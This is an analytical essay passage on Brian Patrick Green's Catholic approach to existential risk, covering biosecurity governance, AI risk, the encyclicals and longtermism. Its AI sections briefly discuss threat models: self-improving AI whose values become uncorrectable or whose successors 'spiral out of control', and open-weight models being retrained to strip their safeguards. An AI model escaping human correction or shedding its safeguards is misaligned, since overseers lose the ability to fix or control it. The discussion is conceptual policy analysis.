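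By 2013, according to Baum and Wilson, customers could order custom strands of DNA online for several thousand dollars or buy a machine that made them, and published research could serve as an instruction manual for engineering deadly viruses. Baum and Wilson distinguish accidents from deliberate attacks, and professionals have been involved in both. Several people caught SARS from laboratories in 2003, and foot-and-mouth virus apparently escaped through a leaky pipe in Britain in 2007. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, sent the 2001 anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States, although he died before any trial.

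Confinement still helps considerably because it limits the number of people who are both able and willing to cause a catastrophe. Suppose one person in a million would release a deadly pathogen if they could make one. If 10,000 people have the ability, the expected number of attackers is 0.01. If 100 million people have it, the expected number is 100. These figures are invented, but they show why an imperfect barrier is much better than none. They also suggest that authorities should control materials as well as credentials, such as by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check what customers order. Machines that let people make DNA at home would weaken this control.

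Steering is difficult when the same experiment is both a good use and a risky one, a problem that crossbows didn't pose. Scientists altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air. The natural virus had killed about 60% of the people with reported infections. The researchers defended the work as a way to prepare for a similar strain that might evolve naturally. A government can easily favour engineered algae that turn carbon dioxide into fuel over a project like that, but it can't sort the flu work by purpose, because learning how to stop the virus overlaps with learning how to make it.

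Baum and Wilson suggest a more practical rule, under which scientists could make a dangerous pathogen only after showing that the chance of its escaping was small enough. This puts the burden of proof on the scientists. It also makes more specific Green's demand that people develop risky technologies "with great care", which on its own would allow almost anything.

Who would enforce such a rule? Green looks to professional societies, while Baum and Wilson look to international law, where they find gaps in three existing treaties:

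- The Convention on Biological Diversity tells countries to manage the risks of modified organisms, but does not require specific steps such as high-security laboratories or safety training.
- The Cartagena Protocol, which builds on that convention, requires risk assessments, but it concentrates on trade and lets each country decide how much protection it wants.
- The Biological Weapons Convention restricts weapons but allows work for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", and does little about laboratory accidents.

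They would fill the gaps with a treaty that binds every country, perhaps one that covers several emerging technologies at once. A single country outside the treaty could host work that all the others had banned. They cite the physicist Richard Seed, who threatened to clone a human in Japan or Mexico if the United States made it illegal.

Unlike a professional society, a treaty can bind governments, but it is very hard to get. Baum and Wilson admit that countries are tired of negotiating treaties, that a ban could give rogue actors a monopoly, and that governments want to keep dangerous tools for their own defence. They suggest starting with non-binding rules. Even a public demonstration of the danger may not change governments' minds. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from scratch. According to *Prologue to the Blog Series "Can We Globally Govern Synthetic Biology Before Disaster?"*, delegates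 to the Biological Weapons Convention hardly mentioned it for at least five years afterwards, although the experiment did help prompt an influential report in the United States.

Baum and Wilson end up closer to Green than their starting point suggests. Monitoring every decision by every researcher would require very intrusive surveillance, which they fear could itself lead to a catastrophe. So they ask researchers, their institutions and their funders to make prevention their top priority. The law would have to rely on the professional conscience that Green wants to cultivate, though it would still be needed for people who lack one.

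Preparation has an advantage over both because vaccine factories, protective masks and systems for spotting outbreaks are useful whether a disease comes from nature, an accident or an attack, and nobody has to identify the culprit beforehand. They may fail against a pathogen that spreads faster than people can respond, but they would also save lives in many lesser disasters.

### Misuse and the machine itself

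Green's views on AI have changed more than his views on biology. In 2017, he dismissed hopes of runaway machine intelligence as mythology, specifically the belief that AI would become "god-like and salvific in its goodness". He did not argue that machines could never improve themselves, and he already counted AI among the possible causes of global catastrophe.

Green later saw people's use of AI as the main danger. In comments from 2024 or earlier that appear in TechTarget's *AI existential risk*, he separated risks that come from AI itself from risks that come from how people use it. AI itself might make simple errors or, at the extreme, gain a will of its own and attack humanity, though he saw no clear way at the time for that to happen. People could use AI for deadlier biological weapons, nuclear weapons on a hair trigger, stronger disinformation and more effective social control. He thought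 there were "vastly more chances" of humans using AI for such purposes than of AI pursuing them by itself.

That may be true, but it doesn't settle which danger is greater. A thousand groups that each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction add up to a risk of about 0.1%, which is less than the risk from a single path with a 1% chance. The two dangers can also combine, as when someone gives a system a harmful goal and then loses control of it. It was reasonable to stress misuse when nobody could describe a plausible path to loss of control, but Green needs probabilities as well as a count of opportunities to support his conclusion.

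He then claims that the realistic existential risks are more mundane. AI-generated content might hold people's attention so well that they miss important issues, and AI-based marketing might lure them into buying things that harm them. He calls this possible existential risk "100% real" because both are already happening. But harmful purchases are not an existential risk by his own 2017 definition. Distraction could contribute to one if it kept people from noticing a danger to the species, but only the distraction is certain. His practical advice is sounder. He says people who practise on today's problems, such as bias, will find it easier to solve bigger ones later.

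In TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism*, published in April 2024, Green says that people who study present harms and people who worry about extinction could spend the time they use fighting each other on solving the problems they care about. He says "doomer" is mainly a label that supporters of rapid AI development give their opponents. He also says that "we're all pursuing the same thing", namely AI that benefits people. That is too generous, because Green can't share a goal with people who would accept the outcome he most wants to prevent. In the same article, the anthropologist Spencer Kaplan describes such people, called "effective accelerationists", who want to build AI as fast as possible and would count it as progress for intelligence even if it wiped out humanity.

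### From uncertainty to slowing down

In June 2024 Green was undecided about whether slower or faster development would be safer. He wrote that small groups of people were running the experiment on everyone "without a control group". He still leaned toward caution, because he read the Church's duty to protect humanity from self-destruction as "a firm stance" in its favor.

Two years later, Green had a more specific reason for caution: recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, published a post on the subject called "When AI Builds Itself". According to Scientific American, the company wanted the world to be able to slow or briefly halt work on the most advanced AI, so that society and safety research could catch up. Green commended the call, Christian reported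 in *Catholic expert commends Anthropic for global call to slow down AI*, an article for the Catholic news agency OSV News. The article gives Green's support for slowing down in the reporter's words. In his quoted remarks, Green explains the danger but does not propose how long a pause should last or what should trigger it.

He describes two ways self-improvement could go wrong. The first is "values lock-in", in which each AI system chooses the values of the successor it designs, so the first system's values carry over to all the later ones. If those values were slightly wrong, humans might no longer be able to correct them. The second is that the process "could spiral out of control" and produce versions "that are not friendly".

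Lock-in keeps values the same when they ought to change. Unfriendly successors are the opposite danger because they lose values that ought to be kept, so some lock-in would be a safeguard if the original values were good. Developers would therefore need to get the first system right, check each new version and keep the ability to correct all of them. That takes time, which is a good reason to slow down before handing the work over to machines.

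Lock-in also answers Green's earlier doubt about how AI could become dangerous by itself. A mistake that people can no longer fix would be enough, even if the AI never hated humanity or suddenly awakened. But lock-in doesn't address the fear behind the argument for developing AI quickly, that cautious developers will fall behind reckless ones. In the Anthropic post, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that any slowdown would need a way to coordinate worldwide, so that bad actors could not exploit it. This is the same problem of universal participation that Baum and Wilson face in biology.

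Self-improvement, which Green describes as "the creation of an automated AI engineer", or very many of them, would also undermine confinement. His 2016 strategy assumes that the people doing risky research belong to a profession, with training, colleagues and a reputation to lose. Automated engineers don't belong to one, and although the humans who run them do, those humans may understand less and less of the work.

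### Who may use a powerful model?

On June 12, 2026, a few days after the post, the Trump administration imposed a crude form of confinement on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It ordered the company to suspend foreign access to them on national security grounds. Anthropic objected but removed access for all users. Green told Christian that it was "better to be safe than sorry", since Mythos had shown powerful abilities for cyberattacks. But he thought the restrictions might be too strict, because they shut out Anthropic's own foreign employees, many of them from friendly countries. He also warned of government overreach.

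His objection is consistent with the 2016 strategy. The government had sorted people by nationality, but Green would sort them by professional standing, and he would trust people like Anthropic's foreign engineers with the work.

Anthropic could withdraw the models because people used them through systems the company controlled. Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. Those developers can't take back copies that have been downloaded, and anyone with suitable computers can run a copy privately and retrain it to remove its safeguards.

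Confinement still works to some extent for AI, because few organizations have the money and computing power to train the most capable models. But Green's strategy limits research and development, and he thinks the larger danger lies in how people use the results. Even if careful professionals build a model, releasing its weights can immediately make it available to millions of people who lack their care and expertise.

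Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers study it for flaws. It also prevents any single company or government from cutting everyone else off from the model, which should matter to Green, given how much he worries about surveillance states. For most models these benefits may well outweigh the risk. But a mistake in releasing a model that could help someone make a pathogen would be permanent, so its developers should first have to show that the risk is small enough, as Baum and Wilson suggest for dangerous pathogens.

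## Catholic teaching, effective altruism and longtermism in Green's case

Rules like that work only if people in many countries accept them, and Green hopes the Catholic Church will help persuade them. The Church has more than a billion members and runs schools, universities and hospitals around the world. He argues that its teaching already commits it to preventing human extinction. He bases this mainly on a line that appears in two encyclicals. In 2026 he welcomed a third encyclical, on AI.

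### Four steps in *Laudato Si'*

*Laudato Si'* is Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment. In a commentary published that August, Green reads it as a document about catastrophic risk and sets out its message in four steps:

1. Science and technology have greatly benefited humanity. Francis is grateful for two centuries of inventions, from steam engines to biotechnology, and especially for modern medicine.
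2. Technology has also made people powerful enough to cause a global catastrophe. Francis writes that it gives those who control it dominance over everyone else, and that "nothing ensures that it will be used wisely".
3. The Church must protect humanity from these dangers. Francis quotes his predecessor, Benedict XVI, who wrote that "she must above all protect mankind from self-destruction".
4. The Church should work with everyone of good will. Green doesn't expect all Catholics to act on the encyclical, and says that even if they did, it would not be enough.

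Francis clearly believes that technology has helped people, that it has become dangerous and that Catholics should cooperate with others. Green goes further in his comment on the line from Benedict, where he says that the Church is now "officially in the business of protecting humankind from extinction" and that Francis wants Catholics to work against every type of catastrophic and existential risk. Whether Green is right depends on what Benedict meant.

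### What Benedict wrote

Benedict XVI (2009) discusses the environment in paragraph 51 of *Caritas in Veritate*, an encyclical on economic and human development. He says that the Church must defend earth, water and air as gifts that belong to everyone, and that above all she must protect mankind from self-destruction. By "above all" he means that protecting people comes before protecting earth, water and air, not that survival comes before everything else the Church cares about.

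Benedict then calls for a "human ecology". He thinks a society that treats people badly will also treat nature badly. His examples of bad treatment are disrespect for the right to life, artificial conception and research that destroys embryos. None of these would cause human extinction, so he seems to use "self-destruction" to mean moral as well as physical ruin.

The word clearly covers nuclear war and severe climate change. It can also cover an engineered pandemic or a disaster caused by AI, since people would have made what killed them, although Benedict mentions neither in that passage. It does not naturally cover an asteroid or a supervolcano. A Catholic who wants the Church to prepare for those has better support in paragraph 50, where Benedict describes a "grave duty" to hand on the earth in a condition that later generations can "worthily inhabit". In a message for the World Day of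 Peace that December, Benedict XVI (2009) repeated that people are responsible to future generations and the poor for how they use the environment. A duty to leave people a habitable planet is also a reason to deflect an asteroid, though Benedict was thinking of pollution and wasted resources.

The line cannot settle policy either. Green takes it to favour caution about AI, but people who want to speed up AI because they think it will save lives could also quote it, and Benedict gives no way to decide which side is right.

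### Monks, mills and clocks

Green argued in 2017 that the Catholic Church has been technologically optimistic in practice, "perhaps more so than any other organization" in history, even though its caution about AI and its condemnation of contraception and IVF can make it look like an opponent of technology in general. The oldest known tidal mill, for example, stood at an Irish monastery and dates from the seventh or eighth century. Carthusian monks drilled Europe's first artesian well in 1126. Churches and monasteries also bought so many mechanical clocks that they helped create the clockmaking industry.

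Green thinks most of the exceptions are weapons and techniques for controlling reproduction. He describes the Church as "anti-bad-technology". He says it now seems to say no so often because humanity has become more like a head of state, who needs to be counseled against starting a war, and less like a baby, who doesn't.

The examples show that Catholic institutions often welcomed useful machines, but not that Catholic belief was the cause, because the Church employed a large share of literate people in medieval Europe. Green also admits that theologians mostly ignored the subject. Aquinas gave the virtue of making things just two articles out of thousands in the *Summa Theologiae*, his main work. The history is therefore good evidence against the view that Catholics must fear technology. It is much weaker evidence that the Church can tell in advance which technologies are too dangerous to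 build, as Green's programme requires.

### Love, survival and Aquinas

Green gives his fullest religious argument for survival in his 2024 essay. The Bible commands people to love God and their neighbours. In the theology Green follows, God is existence itself, so to love God is to will to exist, and to love one's neighbour is to do what keeps people alive. Evil destroys itself and bystanders too. "Love requires human survival", he writes, and it also requires relationships and truth.

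Love of neighbour is a very strong reason to prevent most kinds of extinction, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill everyone's neighbours. It would have less force if people stopped having children, as Stoner proposes, because that wouldn't kill anyone. Green could reply that people who love life would want to share it, but that appeals to generosity towards people who don't exist yet, which needs a separate argument.

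The argument must also be about humanity as a whole, because if loving God required each person to try to stay alive, martyrs would be failing to love God. Christians honour martyrs, and Green's essay mentions one, Thomas More, whom Henry VIII executed. In 2026 Green told Labberton that people should value one another so highly that they are "willing to die to care for each other".

Green credits his five basic values, which run from survival to truth-seeking, to a single article of the *Summa*, in which Aquinas asks whether natural law has one precept or several. Aquinas answers by sorting human goods according to people's natural inclinations. Like everything else that exists, people tend to preserve themselves. Like other animals, they mate and raise their young. As rational beings, they want to know the truth about God and to live in society.

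Green's list is a fair modern paraphrase of Aquinas's, with "sustainability" replacing the continuation of the species through children. But Aquinas puts self-preservation first because humans share this inclination most widely with other things. For him, the highest good is knowing God. Aquinas therefore supports treating survival as a basic good, but gives little support to Green's stronger claim that it comes before all the others. Green also leaves out the words "about God", which helps him to present the list as secular philosophy.

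In the same essay, Green asks for AI that would "monitor and limit unsustainable activities" and reduce the worst antisocial behaviour. Such a system would closely resemble the surveillance state he fears. He offsets this by saying that society should respect even a mistaken conscience and restrict only actions. Benedict XVI offers a more practical safeguard in *Caritas in Veritate* with the principle of subsidiarity, under which larger bodies help smaller ones without taking over their decisions. Anyone who wants strong institutions to prevent extinction has reason to take seriously his warning that global governance needs this principle if it is not to produce "a dangerous universal power of a tyrannical nature".

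### Leo XIV on artificial intelligence

Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on AI, in May 2026. Green told Labberton that it exceeded his highest expectations. The encyclical opens with a choice between two building projects in the Bible, the Tower of Babel and the walls of Jerusalem. Green reads Babel as a single uniform project that ends in "one big totalitarian hug". Jerusalem is the alternative because Nehemiah, who led the rebuilding, first asked the people of the city how to do it.

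Green sees the rest of the encyclical as an account of human dignity and the Catholic social principles built on it, followed by chapters on AI, on particular ethical problems, and on the contrast between a culture of power and a "civilization of love". He says the pope writes abstractly and leaves others to turn his ideas into policy. Green has discussed the encyclical with ambassadors at the United Nations in Geneva, and he reports some people in the technology industry now worry that they have been building Babel.

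Green's summary of the encyclical does not mention human extinction. It comes closest to loss of control in its account of paragraph 98, where Green says Leo describes AI as fast-changing and not well understood. Paragraph 99 lists several things that AI is not. Some readers think the two paragraphs contradict each other, but Green calls this a "fruitful tension". Both can be true if paragraph 99 is about what kind of being AI is, since a machine could lack a mind or a soul and still do things that its makers did not expect or know how to stop.

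At a campus panel reported in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Are we Building Babel or Jerusalem?*, Green said that if companies build artificial general intelligence, AI as good as a human being, then "we get replaced". He said Pope Leo does not want that future. This is a worry about dignity and power, and it does not show that Leo teaches anything about extinction. On Green's account, the encyclical is more useful for a danger that Green's own 2017 definitions of risk left out, a lasting tyranny in which everyone survives.

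### Links with Bostrom and his colleagues

Green's interest in extinction has led him to many of the same organizations and ideas as effective altruists and longtermists. In 2017 he cited Bostrom approvingly on differential technological development, the idea of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Green remarked that the idea had attracted much attention in secular philosophy, although Catholic teaching had contained it for centuries. He also listed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford among the groups whose work Catholics should, in effect, join "zealously". According to the author note in his 2024 essay, Green belongs to the AI safety research community of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology.

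These links show a shared concern, but the reasons for it may be very different. Green's essays on Catholicism and technology from 2015, 2017 and 2024 do not mention effective altruism or longtermism by name, so the agreements and disagreements described below are inferred from what he says on related subjects. Other Catholics have addressed the subject directly. In *A Theologian's Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk*, Wyg (2022) introduces himself as a priest researching how the Church can engage with longtermism.

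### Some people, or as many as possible

The best-known longtermist argument is a calculation in Bostrom's 2013 paper. It assumes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If each person lives for about a century, that makes 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>-8</sup>, would then save a hundred million lives in expectation. On these numbers, even such a small reduction in risk does more good than saving a million people today.

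Green takes from Jonas a duty to ensure that humanity exists, and this duty does not depend on how many people there will be. Suppose humanity could last a billion years with either one billion or ten billion people alive at a time, all of them equally happy. A longtermist who adds up everyone's welfare would say the larger population is ten times better, but either population would fulfill Green's duty. Benedict's duty to future generations also doesn't require anyone to maximize their number, because it concerns the condition of the world they inherit.

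This spares Green some uncomfortable conclusions, such as letting a million people die for the sake of a tiny change in humanity's odds of survival. But a duty that humanity exist also gives him no way to decide how to divide money between, for example, asteroid detection and malaria nets. The longtermist's calculation does give an answer, though it may be wrong.

Green might object to doing the calculation at all. He told Labberton that reducing "the sacredness of human life to mere numbers" is at the core of the technocratic paradigm, Francis's term for treating the world and its people as raw material. He was talking about generals who accept heavy losses because their country has more men, and he did not mention effective altruists, who could fairly answer that they count people because each one matters. Green himself gives a good example of the value of counting. Students at his university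 analysed about 100,000 small-business loans and found that lenders favoured white applicants and men, an injustice nobody could have seen by looking at one applicant at a time.

Green also said that every human being has "equal, infinite dignity". This makes more sense as a limit on how people may treat one another, which still allows them to consider how many lives they can save. If dignity were an infinite quantity, two people would have no more of it than one, and there would be no reason to rescue the larger of two groups from a fire.

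### Transhumanism

Green and many longtermists differ more sharply over transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology, perhaps until they become something else. In 2017 Green wrote that humanity could be destroyed "by death, or by transformation into something no longer human". He argued that the Church should protect mankind from self-destruction by reducing the risk of extinction, limiting the bad effects of transhumanism, and encouraging the settlement of space.

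Green approves of some forms of enhancement, including longer healthy lives and growth in knowledge and goodness, and says it is good to make humanity "the best that it can naturally be". But he objects that transhumanists may put lesser goods in the place of God and may use some people as mere instruments to benefit others.

If people gradually and voluntarily turned themselves into wiser, happier beings over a thousand years, and no longer belonged to our species, Green's 2017 wording implies that humanity would have been destroyed. Bostrom, who worries about permanently losing the chance to make such changes, might regard the same future as a great success. Longtermists don't have to agree with Bostrom, since someone can care about the distant future and want ordinary humans to live in it. But those who agree with him cannot simply join Green in protecting "humanity", because they and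 Green want to protect different things.

Green's position would be clearer if he said how much change is too much. The question is pressing for his third task because, after a few generations, settlers on Mars might well want to alter their children's genes to cope with the radiation and low gravity. A colony founded to save humanity from extinction could then become the first place where people stopped being human in Green's sense.

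### A Thomist view of effective altruism

In *Human Extinction from a Thomist Perspective*, Riedener (2021) asks how much existential risk matters if one starts from Aquinas instead of utilitarianism. Riedener concludes that driving ourselves extinct would be a complete failure to fulfil our God-given nature and "a radical form of hubris". A Thomist can therefore share effective altruists' alarm about existential risk without adding up future lives.

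The reasons still make a difference. A utilitarian would put equal effort into preventing an asteroid strike and a badly designed AI if each would kill everyone and the chances and costs were the same. Hubris is a fault in what people do, so it strengthens the case against building the AI but not the case for watching for asteroids. Benedict's word "self-destruction" likewise applies only to disasters that people cause.

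Aquinas would accept a good deal of effective altruism. He held that people owe their surplus to the poor, which is at least as demanding as the tenth of income that MacAskill recommends giving away. But he would disagree with the many effective altruists who think a stranger's need counts as much as a relative's. He taught that people should normally do more for those closest to them, except when a stranger is in extreme need and the relative is not. That exception covers many of the people whom effective altruists try to help, but it is harder to extend to people who may live a million years from now.

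He would also object to some means. In Christianity Today's *What Silicon Valley’s New Ethical Thinking Gets Right—and Wrong* (2024), Maaike Harmsen, a Dutch theologian in the Protestant Reformed tradition, praises effective altruists for their generosity and their attention to future risks, but sees a tendency to let the ends justify the means. The example is Sam Bankman-Fried, who cited both effective altruism and longtermism as reasons for founding the cryptocurrency company FTX and went to prison for a huge fraud. Effective altruists can reply that their own principles condemn the fraud because it did enormous harm. Aquinas would think that answer incomplete. He forbade even a lie told to save someone from danger, so he would still condemn a fraud that nobody discovered and that paid for a million malaria nets.

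Harmsen also doubts that the Good Samaritan, who stopped to help a wounded stranger, asked whether this was the best use of his time and money. Green may be closer to the effective altruists on this point, since he wrote in 2017 that a truly prudent person would use the best available means "to maximize their beneficial impact on the world". He wants people to become morally better first, and then to do good efficiently.

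### Which critics of longtermism have a case against Green?

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that the value of the future can be calculated, and says that longtermists calculate it badly. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, identifies these errors:

- Longtermists often discuss the total risk over humanity's whole future, when people today can mostly affect the risk in their own period. A billion years is ten million centuries. To have even a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep the risk down to about 1.4 in a million in every century.
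- They ignore background risk. People who survive one danger may soon die from another, so preventing the first may not gain them a long future.
- They neglect population dynamics. The planet may have room for a vast population that never comes into being, for instance because people choose to have few children.

High estimates of risk also tend to weaken the longtermist case for reducing it, as Thorstad (2022) shows in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, using an extension of a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In a simple version of the model, every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount. The expected number of future centuries is then (1 − *r*)/*r*, which falls as *r* rises.

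| Risk in each century | Expected future centuries | Centuries gained by cutting this century's risk by a tenth | Centuries gained by cutting it by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.1 | 1 |

Cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains a tenth of a century, however dangerous the world is. Cutting it by one percentage point gains less in a more dangerous world, because the people it saves will probably not survive long. Longtermists can avoid this result if the present is unusually dangerous and the risk will later fall and stay low.

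Thorstad's calculations don't affect Green's view that humanity has a duty to exist, since that duty doesn't depend on how long the future will be. But they add to the case against calling extinction an infinite loss, because the expected future lasts only four centuries in the most dangerous case in the table. They also count against inferring from Green's gloomy outlook that preventing extinction must be worth more than helping the poor. To answer Thorstad, Green would have to argue that the danger will pass. His hopes for space settlement could support this argument, but only if self-sufficient colonies would make humanity much safer permanently.

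In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticize the people who study existential risk and how they work. They want the field to separate the ethics of extinction from the analysis of how it might happen, use newer research on risk assessment, become more diverse and make its policy advice more democratic. Green does well on diversity because he brings in a religious tradition with followers on every continent and his concern began in the Marshall Islands.

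Green's record on democracy is mixed. His complaint that small groups are running the AI experiment on everyone else is close to Cremer and Kemp's concern. But he would confine risky research to professionals, who are also a small group, and he relies on societies that the public does not elect. He also thinks humanity is morally required to settle other planets. If governments acted on that, billions of people would have to help pay for it, including many who would rather spend the money on Earth.
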